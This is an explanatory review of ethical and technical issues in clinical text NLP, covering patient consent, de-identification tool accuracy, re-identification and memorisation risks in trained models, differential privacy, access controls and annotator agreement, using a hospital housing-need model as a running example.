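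Skorburg and Friesen go further and argue that ethical oversight doesn't fit this kind of research. US rules require board review only at institutions that receive federal funds. The rules are also designed for studies like drug trials, with identifiable participants, a clear end and an intervention that the board can assess in advance. In text mining, somebody else may carry out the intervention years later. A model can also turn public data into medical data. A suicide risk score calculated from someone's tweets is far more sensitive than the tweets, yet the US health privacy law that covers data collected in clinics does not protect it.

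Accepting a website's terms doesn't amount to informed consent. Skorburg and Friesen discuss a 2012 experiment in which researchers altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 Facebook users and treated acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. Facebook's terms of service were about 6,700 words long at the time and would have taken the average reader over half an hour to read, but people typically spend about half a minute on such documents.

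Researchers can ask people for permission to use their words, at least on a small scale. Skorburg and Friesen also describe a 2018 study of suicide risk that used text from 186 people who had attempted suicide and donated their data through the website OurDataHelps. But the full dataset included 418 people who had attempted suicide, so the text from more than half of them must have come from public Twitter posts.

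Public posts may also be of limited use. In *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, Di Cara (2023) reviewed 119 datasets and found that researchers had built 103 of them by searching for keywords or phrases. A search for "I have depression" misses people who have it but never mention it. An AI ethicist interviewed for *Natural Language Processing in Clinical Research Recruitment* thought that finding trial participants through social media carried too much reputational risk for too little biomedical gain. That is one expert's opinion, but the limits of keyword searches give it some support.

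### Who is missing from the notes

Clinical text also has gaps, and most of them appear before anyone asks for consent. People who don't see a doctor have no notes, and those who do may not be treated at the hospitals that share data. MIMIC, one of the few large public collections, covers only critical-care patients at a single US centre. Of the 47 trial-recruitment studies in the review, 34 took place in the United States and none in Africa, Australia or South America. Only four of the algorithms were trained on text in a language other than English, two on Chinese and two on French.

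Some patients also have more written about them than others. Mental health records are mostly narrative, as Ford and colleagues note, while other specialties record more information as codes. A model trained on all of a hospital's text will learn more from the patients with the longest notes.

Besides insisting on complete records, developers can widen the gap by filtering notes by length when they clean the data. DiMaio and colleagues started with 37,437 occupational therapy notes from the centre's older record system and kept 27,462 after removing the very short and very long ones. Their reason was sensible, since short notes were less likely to follow the standard format. But a five-word note such as "Sleeping in car, declined SW" contains information the housing model needs.

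Requiring consent then removes more people from the data. Participants in all of Fitzpatrick and colleagues' groups worried that missing or unrepresentative data would cause bias. Many expected donors to be disproportionately white and middle class, and to include fewer people with rare diseases or sensitive records. One NLP researcher pointed out that people who trust the project less won't consent. These were predictions, not measurements, but an example with invented numbers shows how such a bias would work.

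Suppose that 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a housing need. The hospital asks everyone to opt in, and 60% of patients without a housing need agree, but only 30% of those with one do. The dataset then contains 540 patients without a need and 30 with one, so the share with a need falls from 10% to about 5%. If the hospital instead lets patients opt out, and 3% of those without a need and 10% of those with one do so, 873 and 90 remain, and the share is about 9%. Patients with a housing need are still more than three times as likely to object, but so few patients object that the dataset hardly changes.

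Losing examples may do more damage than the change in percentages. With opt-in, the model has 30 patients to learn from instead of 100, and the missing 70 may be the ones who distrust the hospital most. Their notes might record more missed appointments and refused referrals. If the hospital also tests the model only on patients who agreed, it won't find out whether the model performs worse for the others.

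Rogers and colleagues accept that a perfectly representative dataset may not be possible, and ask researchers to document who is in the data and who is absent. This documentation doesn't make the data more representative, but hospitals that later want to use the model can check it to see who is missing.

### Strict consent and what it costs

The case for asking each patient holds even if no one is harmed. Patients tell doctors things in order to get treatment, and using their words for something else without asking treats those words as the hospital's property. A patient who later changes their mind can ask the hospital to delete their notes, but this doesn't undo what a trained model has already learned, so the hospital should ask before training. And if the jurors were right that distrust makes people withhold information, using notes without permission would make future notes less complete,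 including those that clinicians need for treatment.

Refusing access also harms patients, but this harm is easy to overlook because no one can name the patients affected. Ford and colleagues report that many UK research groups see refusals as the main barrier to their work. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a major research database of GP records, stopped supplying free text in 2016. Skorburg and Friesen describe a study of 5,588 people with serious mental illness in which the coded records identified 10.7% as smokers, while software that read the free-text notes identified 64.1%. A service that used only the codes to plan help with smoking would have missed most of the people who needed it.

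Telling people more before they consent can also shrink a dataset. For AI tools that transcribe appointments, the review *For the record* cites consent rates of 81.6% after a brief explanation and 55.3% after a fuller one that covered data storage and corporate involvement. The gap supports the case for strict consent, since some people who agreed after the brief explanation might have refused had they known more. But the fuller explanation also leaves researchers with a smaller and possibly more skewed dataset.

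Skorburg and Friesen are critical of current oversight, but they don't think every project needs individual consent. They would often do without it for a short project that uses de-identified data to build a tool and then deletes the data. They think consent matters more when the risks are larger, the data is especially sensitive or kept for longer, or its eventual uses are significant or unknown.

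By that standard, the hospital could reasonably train its housing model on de-identified notes, on its own servers, if patients can opt out. It should ask patients individually before letting a vendor keep their notes to improve other products, because the later uses are unknown and patients tend to object to this. Patients also have to know about the opt-out. The hospital can check by asking a sample of them whether they have heard of it, and it can count objections by ward and age group to see whether the people the model is meant to help are opting out.

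## How well do de-identification and private training protect patients?

A hospital that trains its housing model on de-identified notes relies on software to find the identifying details, because checking several thousand notes by hand would take staff too long. It also relies on the finished model not reproducing text from those notes. Researchers have tested both and found that neither is fully reliable.

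### What counts as de-identified

De-identification software finds the identifiers in a note, such as names, dates and phone numbers, then masks or replaces each one. Masking turns "Mr Ortiz came from Harbor House on 3 May" into "[NAME] came from [PLACE] on [DATE]". Replacement substitutes invented details of the same type, as in "Mr Brennan came from Elm House on 19 May".

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the main US health privacy law, accepts two methods of de-identification, described in Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy*. Under Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 types of identifying information, including names and addresses. Under expert determination, an expert certifies that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. Safe Harbor is easier to apply and check, but its list is open-ended because the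 last item covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026, *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*). IntuitionLabs quotes the US health department as acknowledging that data de-identified by either method "retains some risk of identification".

AI in Medicine's *Deidentifying Medical Records* calls HIPAA rule-based and contrasts it with the General Data Protection Regulation. The European regulation uses a test rather than a list of identifiers, and treats data as anonymous only if nobody could identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. If a hospital replaces names with codes and keeps the key, the data still counts as personal data for that hospital.

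The two approaches can lead to different decisions about the same note. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of a record containing the sentence "the accident was widely reported in the press". A team using the Safe Harbor list might well leave that sentence in, since it contains no name, date or place. Under the European test, the team would have to consider whether someone could find the newspaper story.

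### What 99% recall leaves behind

Developers usually report a de-identification tool's recall (or sensitivity), the share of identifiers it finds. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 notes with ten identifiers each, and its tool has 99% recall. The tool would miss 10,000 of the million identifiers. If the misses are independent, the chance that it removes all ten identifiers from a note is 0.99^10, or about 0.904, so about 9,600 notes would still contain at least one. At 99.9% recall, that number falls to about 1,000, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points would protect more than 8,000 notes.

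In practice, the identifiers a tool misses tend to cluster. A tool that doesn't recognise a clinic's name will miss it in every note from that clinic. Because of this clustering, fewer notes may be affected, but some will leak several details. Some missed identifiers also reveal more than others. In the notes that Palacios and colleagues studied, 72% of the identifiers were dates, so a tool could do badly on names and still have a high overall score.

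### How accurate are the tools?

Older de-identification tools use rules and lists of names, newer ones use neural models trained on labelled notes, and the most recent use general language models. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) compared all three kinds on nursing notes and discharge summaries from a Boston hospital, with invented identifiers replacing the real ones, and on search queries written by a language model. The table gives each tool's recall, and the last column shows how much ordinary text it removed from the nursing notes by mistake.

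| Tool | Method | Nursing notes | Discharge summaries | Synthetic queries | Other text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deid | Rules and lists, some made for these nursing notes | 97.3% | 92.1% | 85.9% | 0.2% |
| Philter | Rules and lists | 91.5% | 99.4% | 96.7% | 7.8% |
| Stanford/Penn | Neural model for clinical text | 96.1% | 73.8% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| GLiNER | General neural model | 76.8% | 61.7% | 99.2% | 2.5% |
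| DeidSharp | Patterns, a clinical neural model and a language model | 98.9% | 95.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |

DeidSharp did best on the nursing notes, though its lead over deid there was within the margin of error. Burkin also built DeidSharp and developed its prompt after studying identifiers it had missed in other notes from the same nursing collection, while the other tools ran untuned. Philter's 99.4% also overstates how much it caught, because a tool got credit for covering any part of an identifier. Philter covered only 83.3% of the identifying characters in the discharge summaries.

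The table shows that a tool's score on one kind of text poorly predicts its score on another. Stanford/Penn's recall fell from 96.1% to 73.8% between two sets of notes from the same hospital. The drop may partly reflect how Burkin built the test, since most of it came from names he had inserted into unlabelled gaps, and the tool found over 99% of the other identifiers. But Burkin also cites earlier work in which a neural model trained on one collection found 39% of the names in these nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%.

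Moving a de-identification tool to another hospital is harder still, because staff there write differently. *Privacy-Aware, Public-Aligned* (2025) found that the format of identifiers varied between Scottish hospital sites, and that patients' names were rare in radiology reports but common in the narrative of discharge summaries. The share of identifiers a tool finds also depends on the language. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, 2026) reports a test on general documents in which a combination of 13 detectors found 98.9% of identifiers in English, 86.8% in Chinese and 61.4% in Arabic.

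Palacios and colleagues studied identifiers that only make sense locally, testing eight language models and two purpose-built tools on 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital. The best language model overall found 96.0% of the identifiers. Stanford's TiDE found 75.9%, although it ran without its usual list of patients' details. The language models still missed the names of hospital buildings and abbreviations such as "TCH" for the hospital itself. When the researchers added these categories to the prompt, the best model caught 48 of the 61 local identifiers it had missed. They had found the categories by studying errors on the same notes, so another hospital should expect a smaller gain at first.

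The annotators who labelled the notes had also missed local identifiers. An expert reviewed 49 words or phrases that the models had removed but the annotators had not marked, and judged them all to be genuine identifiers. The team then corrected the labels on the ten notes with the most disagreements. On those notes, the best model's recall with the original prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%, though its output had hardly changed. These were the worst cases, so such a large fall isn't typical. But any published recall figure is too high if the annotators and the tool missed the same identifiers.

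A hospital can act on this with fairly little effort. Before it de-identifies notes for the housing model, it can list the nicknames its staff use for shelters, clinics and wards, add them to the prompt or word list, and measure recall on a sample of its own notes. It should also check whether the tool misses some patients' names more than others. Palacios and colleagues could not check this because they did not extract the details needed to define the groups.

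### What the tools delete by mistake

Precision is the share of removed items that were identifiers. On the nursing notes, DeidSharp's precision was 54%, so almost half of what it removed was harmless. Because identifiers are rare in nursing notes, this was only 0.6% of the non-identifying text. Philter removed 7.8% of that text, or about one character in 13. With a different setting, DeidSharp's precision rose to 83%, but its recall, the share of identifiers it removed, fell to 96.5%. A hospital therefore has to choose between removing more harmless text and missing more identifiers.

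The percentage of text lost is a poor measure of whether the lost words mattered. *Morpheus* (2026), a study of a tool for Greek notes, checked specific kinds of clinical content and found that the tool kept 546 of 554 clinical abbreviations. The hospital could run a similar check on phrases such as "couch surfing" and "lost his lease". If the tool mistakes "Section 8", a US housing subsidy, for an address and removes it, the housing model loses one of its better indicators.

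Prompts can reduce these errors. Palacios and colleagues gave models examples of text to leave alone, and precision rose in all seven that produced valid output. Having a model review its own output was much less successful. When Burkin had the language model review the identifiers it had found, the model rejected about a quarter of the genuine ones.

### Hiding in plain sight

Replacing identifiers with invented ones, a method known as hiding in plain sight, has an advantage over masking them. If a tool masks the names it finds, any name still visible is real, but if it replaces them with invented names, a missed name looks the same as the rest. In the example with 99% recall, the notes would contain 990,000 invented details and 10,000 real ones, so a detail picked at random would have a 1% chance of being real.

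Invented names protect patients less if they look different from the real ones, as can happen when they come from a list of common surnames and the de-identification tool tends to miss unusual ones. They also do little against a reader who is looking for a particular person by name.

Maier and his colleagues compared the two forms of replacement on the same documents, including 400 German discharge letters and 58,636 emails. They simulated an attacker who tries to work out the real names behind the invented ones from how often each appears. The attack recovered none of the replaced names, and the only names it got right were ones the detectors had missed. This shows that the substitution was hard to reverse, but it doesn't directly measure whether a reader could pick out the missed names.

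Maier and colleagues also tested whether software could match different emails to the same person. It ranked the right person first for 72% of queries on the original text. After identifiers were replaced, this fell to 0.9%, or 3.9% if the attacker could train a model for the task. When the team removed a name only if at least two detectors agreed on it, the number of names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816, and the share of queries matched correctly rose from 0.9% to 5.1%. Maier concludes that money is better spent on finding identifiers than on cleverer replacements.

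Whether masks or invented details work better for a model depends on its task. In Maier's tests on clinical letters, invented details had almost no effect on extracting medications, but they did more harm than masks when the task was to classify sections of a letter. For the housing model, "Elm House shelter" keeps a clue that "[PLACE]" removes, provided that the tool replaces one shelter with another. The tool must also move the dates in all of a patient's notes by the same amount, or nobody can tell whether the patient lost their home before or after an operation. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) says that few open tools produce substitutes that are both realistic and consistent across a patient's notes.

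### Details that no list covers

Even a de-identification tool that worked perfectly would leave in the events a record describes, and these can identify the patient. Palacios and colleagues cite a 2013 study of hospital discharge data from Washington State that contained no names or addresses. The study used news reports to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records. That data was coded, and clinical notes usually contain far more detail about a person's life.

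In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how much identifying information remains in notes after de-identification. They used Philter to remove identifiers from 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. They then trained a small language model to predict six facts about each patient or note: sex, borough, the year and month of the note, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and type of insurance. Finally, they searched a database for patients who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

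At best, the method chose the right patient 0.34% of the time. Guessing the most common value for each fact succeeded 0.0091% of the time, so using the notes made a correct match about 37 times as likely. Jiang and colleagues estimate that, at the higher rate, the method would identify about 170 patients in a dataset the size of the public collection MIMIC-IV.

Jiang and colleagues measured how well a model could predict a patient's borough, using AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.83 on the original notes, 0.78 on the de-identified notes and 0.59 on the diagnosis alone. Removing the identifiers made surprisingly little difference. They argue that engineering can't solve the problem, because the medical content that makes a note useful is related to who the patient is and where they live.

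That argument is sound, but the risk to any one patient is harder to judge from this experiment. The simulated attacker had a database containing every patient, which real attackers usually lack, and would not know which one of the 300 guesses was right. Some of the predicted facts were not secret, since Safe Harbor allows a record to state the patient's sex, which the model predicted with over 99.7% accuracy, and the year of a visit. The success rate also depends on the size of the database, because a larger one contains more people who match. But the attack used only six broad facts, and a neighbour who already knows about the eviction and the broken hip could do much better than one in 300.

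Hospitals can test for this kind of attacker without exposing real patients. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) used 298 synthetic notes about 85 invented patients and varied how much background knowledge the attacking software had, up to the original notes. Members of the public in the Scottish study had raised the same worry, that detailed personal histories could reveal someone's identity.

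### What a trained model retains

Memorisation of training passages is hard to measure in medicine because a correct guess may come from general knowledge. A model that continues "metformin for type 2" with "diabetes" has learned medicine, and has revealed nothing about a patient. Researchers therefore use several tests:

- In a reconstruction test, they give the model part of a training record and count how much of the rest it reproduces.
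- In a disclosure test, they check whether it reveals a sensitive fact missing from the prompt, and whether it does so more often for patients in the training data than for others.
- In a membership inference test, they try to tell whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
- In a canary test, they add random labels or phrases to the training data and check whether the model has learned them. Nobody could infer a random label from medical knowledge, so a model that recovers it must have memorised it.

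Early results were reassuring. For *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?* (2021), Lehman, Jain and colleagues trained BERT, a language model designed to fill in missing words, on intensive-care notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC collection. They inserted invented names into the notes before training, then tried to recover the conditions of 27,906 patients from those names. The model scored an AUC of about 0.61. Ranking conditions by how common they were scored 0.93, so an attacker would have learned more from hospital statistics. The result held when the researchers put a patient's name in every sentence. A more sophisticated attack had mixed results, and the researchers warned that other attacks might succeed.

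Models that write text reveal more. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, trained language models to diagnose disease from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale New Haven Health. The models regenerated 3,192 identifiers from those records. In 98 of 200 outputs, reviewers also found potentially sensitive details that aren't standard identifiers, such as stigmatised diagnoses and family relationships. Because 3,192 is a count of identifiers rather than patients, it doesn't show what share of patients were exposed. Tests like these also start from text in the training data, which an outsider may not have.

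Li and colleagues also tested Me-LLaMA, a medical model trained partly on clinical notes from MIMIC-III. Given a short prompt from those notes, it reproduced a run of 30 tokens (words or parts of words) in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for a general model from the same family. Memorisation increased with the size of the model and the length of the prompt. After further training for a specific task, a model still retained up to 87% of what it had memorised from medical text. A hospital therefore can't assume that adapting a vendor's model will erase what it memorised during the vendor's training.

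Copied text in patient notes probably increases the risk of memorisation. Developers often delete duplicate passages before training because models memorise repeated text more readily. But *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that a near-duplicate can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that standard methods for removing duplicates leave near-duplicates in place. Doctors create near-duplicates when they copy a progress note forward and edit it slightly every day, so the patients with the longest stays may have the most of them.

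### Models trained on coded records

Models that learn from sequences of codes instead of notes show milder results. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) tested one trained on MIMIC-IV in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*. The model never predicted a sensitive diagnosis with any confidence when given only basic facts such as age and sex. It did make such predictions for 202 patients in the mental health category when given the first 50 codes of each record.

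Many of those predictions may come from ordinary medical reasoning. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old when the prompt included little beyond a history of falls. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged this prediction for further checks because the model might have memorized a real person's data.

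Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, used a canary test to separate recall from reasoning. They trained a model on the records of 228,508 patients, each given a random label, A or B. The model recovered the labels with an AUC of 0.549, only slightly better than guessing. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients had an AUC of 1.000, so the test can detect strong memorisation. They also prompted the original model with just enough of a record to single out one patient. It predicted depression in 16.4% of attempts for patients in the training data and 16.8% for patients it had never seen.

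This is good evidence that large datasets and sensible training limit memorisation in models of this kind, but it doesn't apply to language models trained on notes. Stibbe and colleagues' model had about 50 million parameters (the values a model adjusts in training), while Me-LLaMA has 13 billion and learned from text.

A low average risk can also hide a few people at high risk. If an attacker guesses whether each of 10,000 people was in the training data, and does no better than chance for 9,900 of them but is always right about the other 100, the overall accuracy is 50.5%. Earlier studies of medical models looked only at such averages, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) measured each patient's risk and found that larger models put many more patients at high risk, and that the risk fell disproportionately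 on underrepresented groups, including groups defined by race, insurance or disease. The housing model could have the same problem, since unusual stories are the easiest to memorise and the people who tell them may be the ones it is meant to help.

Published evaluations of health NLP rarely test privacy, so a hospital that buys a model trained on patients' notes will often have to ask the vendor for a privacy test. It should ask for the results for the patients whose privacy is most at risk, as well as the average.

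### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the finished model. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, let M be the training procedure, and let S be any set of possible results. The procedure is differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

P means probability. The privacy parameter ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. In practice, developers limit how much each training example can influence the model and add random noise at every training step.

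Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. If δ is small enough to ignore, then with ε = 0.5 no attack can make the attacker more than about 62% sure. With ε = 4, the limit rises to about 98%. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit, but at ε = 4 the mathematical guarantee alone gives little protection.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If developers protect each note separately at ε = 4, a patient with five notes gets a guarantee of ε = 20, which is five times weaker. The hospital should ask for per-patient protection for the housing model.

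The noise added to protect privacy reduces a model's accuracy. Dufour and Duncan (2025), in *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, compared ways of training a model to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries. Distillation, in which a model trained with differential privacy teaches a second model, performed best. With ε at 4 or 6, it kept up to 63% of the performance of a model trained without privacy. Membership inference attacks did about as well as guessing, so the protection seemed to work, but this result was an average, with the weakness that Knolle and colleagues describe.

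TUM (2026), the Technical University of Munich's account of the Knolle study, is more optimistic, quoting one of the researchers, Georg Kaissis, as saying that the changes made by differential privacy "do not affect the model’s calculations". Dufour and Duncan's results show that this can't be taken for granted with clinical text. The loss in performance does vary with the task. *PrivMedChat* (2026), which trained a medical chatbot with differential privacy, reports a modest loss of quality that was largely recovered in a later training stage, also private. A housing model that answers only yes or no might lose less than one that chooses among many codes. But capping each patient's influence makes rare patterns, which may include phrases such as "sleeping in car", harder to learn.

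Stricter privacy settings reduce a model's performance more. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested ε from 0.5 to 8, where lower values mean stronger privacy, and found that noise did the most damage at 0.5. Its method, which adjusts the noise during training, also helped most at 0.5. There it cut one model's average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, by 30.5%. Better methods may therefore make strong privacy possible with less loss of performance.

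Further training can reduce a model's accuracy more than differential privacy does. In an experiment in *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026), a small general model scored 57.4% on a test of clinical knowledge before further training on clinical text and 26.8% afterwards. Most of the loss came from the further training, and differential privacy added to it. A hospital should check whether a general model with a good prompt can already find housing needs. If it can, the hospital can avoid training the model on patients' notes, so the model can't memorise them that way, but the hospital still has to control where it sends the notes.

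### Federated learning and synthetic notes

In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their notes. Each hospital trains a copy on its own servers and sends the changes to a coordinator, which averages them and sends back an improved model, and this cycle repeats many times. The notes never leave the hospitals, so there is no central collection to steal, and the model learns from more than one hospital's patients and abbreviations.

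In federated learning, the notes stay at each hospital, but the shared model can still memorise them. Li and colleagues recovered identifiers from finished models, so it would have made no difference where the training took place. The model updates that hospitals send can also reveal something about the notes used to produce them, particularly when there are only a few notes. Federated learning therefore needs differential privacy or a similar protection as well, with the same loss of accuracy.

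Synthetic notes are generated text that resembles real notes. Their safety depends on the generator's training data. A generator can't reveal patients' records if it wasn't trained on any, but one trained on real notes can memorise and repeat them, so its output needs testing like any other model's. The study of artificial mental health records tested whether its generator reproduced rare phrases from the training data. The researchers had started from de-identified records and removed the least common words, but they recognised that a reference to a rare event could still come through.

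A developer can train the generator with differential privacy, and the same guarantee then covers everything the generator writes. Dufour and Duncan included this approach in their comparison, and it performed worse than distillation at the settings where distillation did best.

Synthetic text can also make a tool look better than it is. In Burkin's comparison, GLiNER found 99.2% of the identifiers in synthetic queries but only 76.8% in nursing notes and 61.7% in discharge summaries. A hospital can safely use synthetic notes to write and debug its software, but it should not rely on them to decide whether the software works.

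### Controlling who gets the notes

Since some risk always remains, many data holders also restrict access. PhysioNet, the research archive that distributes MIMIC, gives the notes only to credentialed users, who complete training and sign a data use agreement. The restriction can extend to new material made from the notes. In *EHRNote-ChatQA*, Kim, Yeo and colleagues (2026) wrote 16,072 question-and-answer pairs about MIMIC discharge summaries and released them only through PhysioNet's credentialed access.

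Data use agreements protect patients in ways that de-identification can't. A researcher who has signed one has a reason not to look for a neighbour in the notes, even if the neighbour's story is recognisable. Agreements also fit the views of some patients, who accept lighter anonymisation when they trust the researchers. But the benefit is hard to measure, because someone who breaks an agreement is unlikely to report it.

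The known gaps concern what people release after they get access to patient data. Lehman and colleagues noted in 2021 that people had to complete training to see MIMIC notes, while anyone could usually download models trained on them. This matters more now that models can reproduce passages from their training data. Burkin points out that the public package for the deid tool includes its output for all the nursing notes, although only credentialed users can access the notes themselves.

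Data use agreements often bar researchers from sending notes to outside language models, but these agreements depend on how researchers work day to day. Burkin used an AI assistant to write his software and had to keep the notes away from it. During the study, he relied on instructions to the assistant and on a testing program that gave it only counts and rates. A later audit of the assistant's logs found no text from the notes, and he has since blocked its access to them. Blocking access from the start would have been safer, because a block doesn't depend on anyone following instructions.

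Hospitals have the same problem with their own staff. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data* (Diaz, 2026) reported in October that an employee had put patient data into an AI tool that Johns Hopkins had not approved. This did not require an attacker to defeat de-identification or extract data from a model.

Jiang and colleagues want regular outside audits and stricter vetting for access to riskier data. They also argue that models trained on de-identified notes need the same care as the notes. For the housing model, the hospital could keep both the notes and the trained model on its own servers, block outside AI services on the machines that hold them, and log who uses them. It should also give staff an approved AI tool, since people who have one are less likely to paste a patient's notes into an unapproved one.

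## Who should label clinical text, and how far can the labels be trusted?

Privacy rules for patients' notes also limit who can label them. Researchers who study public text can hire hundreds of strangers online, but a hospital needs annotators it trusts with medical records. These are often its own clinicians, researchers or students, and most of them have other work to do.

### How to label a set of notes

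A careful team works through roughly these steps:

1. Define the target with the people who will act on the output. Social workers should help decide whether a cousin's sofa counts as a housing need.
2. Write guidelines with examples, including what to do when a note is silent or contradicts itself.
3. Have two people label a small pilot batch, compare their answers and rewrite any rule they read differently.
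4. Have two people label the real notes, or at least a good share of them, without seeing each other's answers.
5. Measure how far they agree.
6. Ask a third person to settle the disagreements, which is known as adjudication.
7. Record who the annotators were, what instructions they had, how far they agreed and how the team settled the rest.

Ralevski and colleagues did most of this for a real version of the housing task. They interviewed clinicians, social workers and resource specialists before drafting their guidelines, then refined the drafts with them. A note could be labelled as showing stable housing, current instability or past instability, or as "unknown" if it had no information on housing. A yes-or-no label would have treated that missing information as evidence that the patient had a home. Three of the researchers did the labelling. Only about a quarter of the notes had two labellers,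 so most of the labels rest on one person's reading.

*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter labelling pilot for a system that looks for side effects of cancer immunotherapy in clinical notes. A physician and an experienced research coordinator labelled batches of 10 to 20 notes and revised the guidelines after each batch, until their agreement passed 0.70 for every type of side effect. An oncologist ruled on the difficult cases.

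### What agreement can and can't show

Two annotators who labelled notes at random would still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa measures how far they agree beyond that. Suppose two annotators each label the same 200 notes for housing need:

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A says no | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

They agree on 170 of the 200 notes, or 0.85. Annotator A says yes to 25% of the notes and B to 20%. If they had chosen at random at those rates, both would have said yes to 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 of the notes and no to 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60, so they would have agreed on 0.65 by chance. Kappa divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

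κ = (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

The 85% agreement looked high mainly because most notes don't mention a housing problem. The annotators agreed on only half of the 60 notes that at least one of them labeled "yes".

There is no fixed standard for a good kappa. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) uses a scale on which 0.40 to 0.59 is weak. Ralevski and colleagues used a different scale and called their kappa of 0.589 for housing moderate.

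Kappa also depends on how common the target is. If housing needs were rarer, the annotators might both say yes to 5 notes and no to 165, with the other 30 disagreements split 20 and 10 as before. They would still agree on 85% of the notes, but kappa would fall to 0.17. A hospital that compares its kappa with a published one should therefore check how many positive cases each set contained.

Annotators can agree on a wrong label, so a high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. Two annotators who both count the cousin's sofa as stable housing agree perfectly on those notes. A team can even raise its kappa by writing an arbitrary rule for the doubtful cases. Kappa also doesn't show why annotators disagree. Annotator A said yes more often than B, which might mean that A has a broader definition or that B was skimming. Somebody has to read the 30 disputed notes to find out why they differed.

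Clinical training doesn't guarantee agreement. Sylolypavan and colleagues cite an earlier study in which clinical annotators looked for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports and agreed barely more than expected by chance (kappa = 0.085).

### Different experts, different models

Sylolypavan and colleagues also tested how such disagreement affects a model, using measurements rather than text. Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital reviewed the same 60 sets of readings and rated how ill the patients were on a five-point scale. Each set contained six values, such as heart rate and drug doses. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another intensive-care unit.

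The average kappa between pairs of models was 0.255. The models agreed less about patients who were about to leave intensive care alive than about those who were about to die. A hospital that hired one consultant to label its data would therefore have got a noticeably different model if it had hired another. Sixty examples is a tiny training set, and most of the models performed poorly, so some of the disagreement may come from unstable models. But the consultants had disagreed to a similar degree about the original 60 cases.

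The usual remedy is to combine the experts' labels. A model trained on the majority rating of all 11 consultants had an F1 score of 0.254 on the new patients. The score rose to 0.438 when the researchers used the majority rating of only those consultants whose own ratings a model could reproduce well. They conclude that teams should check how well a model can learn each expert's labels before taking a vote.

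I would be cautious about that advice for the housing model.

A model could perfectly learn the labels of an annotator who answered "no" to every note, but those labels would be useless. Two of the consultants gave ratings that were easy to learn, but the models trained on them barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.27), so doctors can be consistent and still apply different standards. The test also scored the models on whether patients left intensive care alive or died within the hour, which isn't quite what the consultants had rated.

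Another option is to keep the disagreement in the data. If two of three annotators say that a note shows a housing need, the team can train the model to give it a score of about two-thirds instead of a firm yes. This can preserve information about borderline cases that adjudication would discard. However, some disagreements are just mistakes, and a social worker eventually needs a yes or no. In a related approach, Sylolypavan and colleagues averaged the predictions of models trained on different consultants' labels. This did well once they excluded the consultants whose labels were hardest for a model to learn, but the experiment was small and used intensive-care readings, so it can't settle the question for clinical notes. The hospital can store each annotator's label next to the adjudicated one, which takes little extra work and lets it test both approaches later.

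### Clues that annotators leave behind

Annotators can also give away the answers without meaning to. The MedNLI dataset tests whether a model can work out what follows from a clinical note. Doctors read a line from a patient's medical history and wrote three sentences about the patient: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. The model has to classify each sentence as one of the three.

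Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, trained a simple classifier on the doctors' sentences without the medical histories. It scored 62.6%, while guessing would have scored 33.3%.

It could do this because the doctors had fallen into habits. To write a false sentence, they often described the patient as healthy, for example with a normal heart rhythm. Of the examples that fitted this pattern, 83.8% were false. For a sentence that might be true, they tended to add a common condition or a likely cause, such as smoking. For a true sentence, they often replaced a specific term with a general one, such as "antibiotic" for clindamycin. A model that learned these habits would appear to understand clinical notes.

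Herlihy and Rudinger then filtered out the examples that simple models found easy. On the rest, the classifier scored about 40%, close to the 37% it would have got by always choosing the most common answer. Some of that drop was inevitable, since the filter keeps the examples that such models get wrong. Herlihy and Rudinger also suggest letting annotators choose from a list of useful conclusions, because busy experts have good reason to write quick, trivial sentences.

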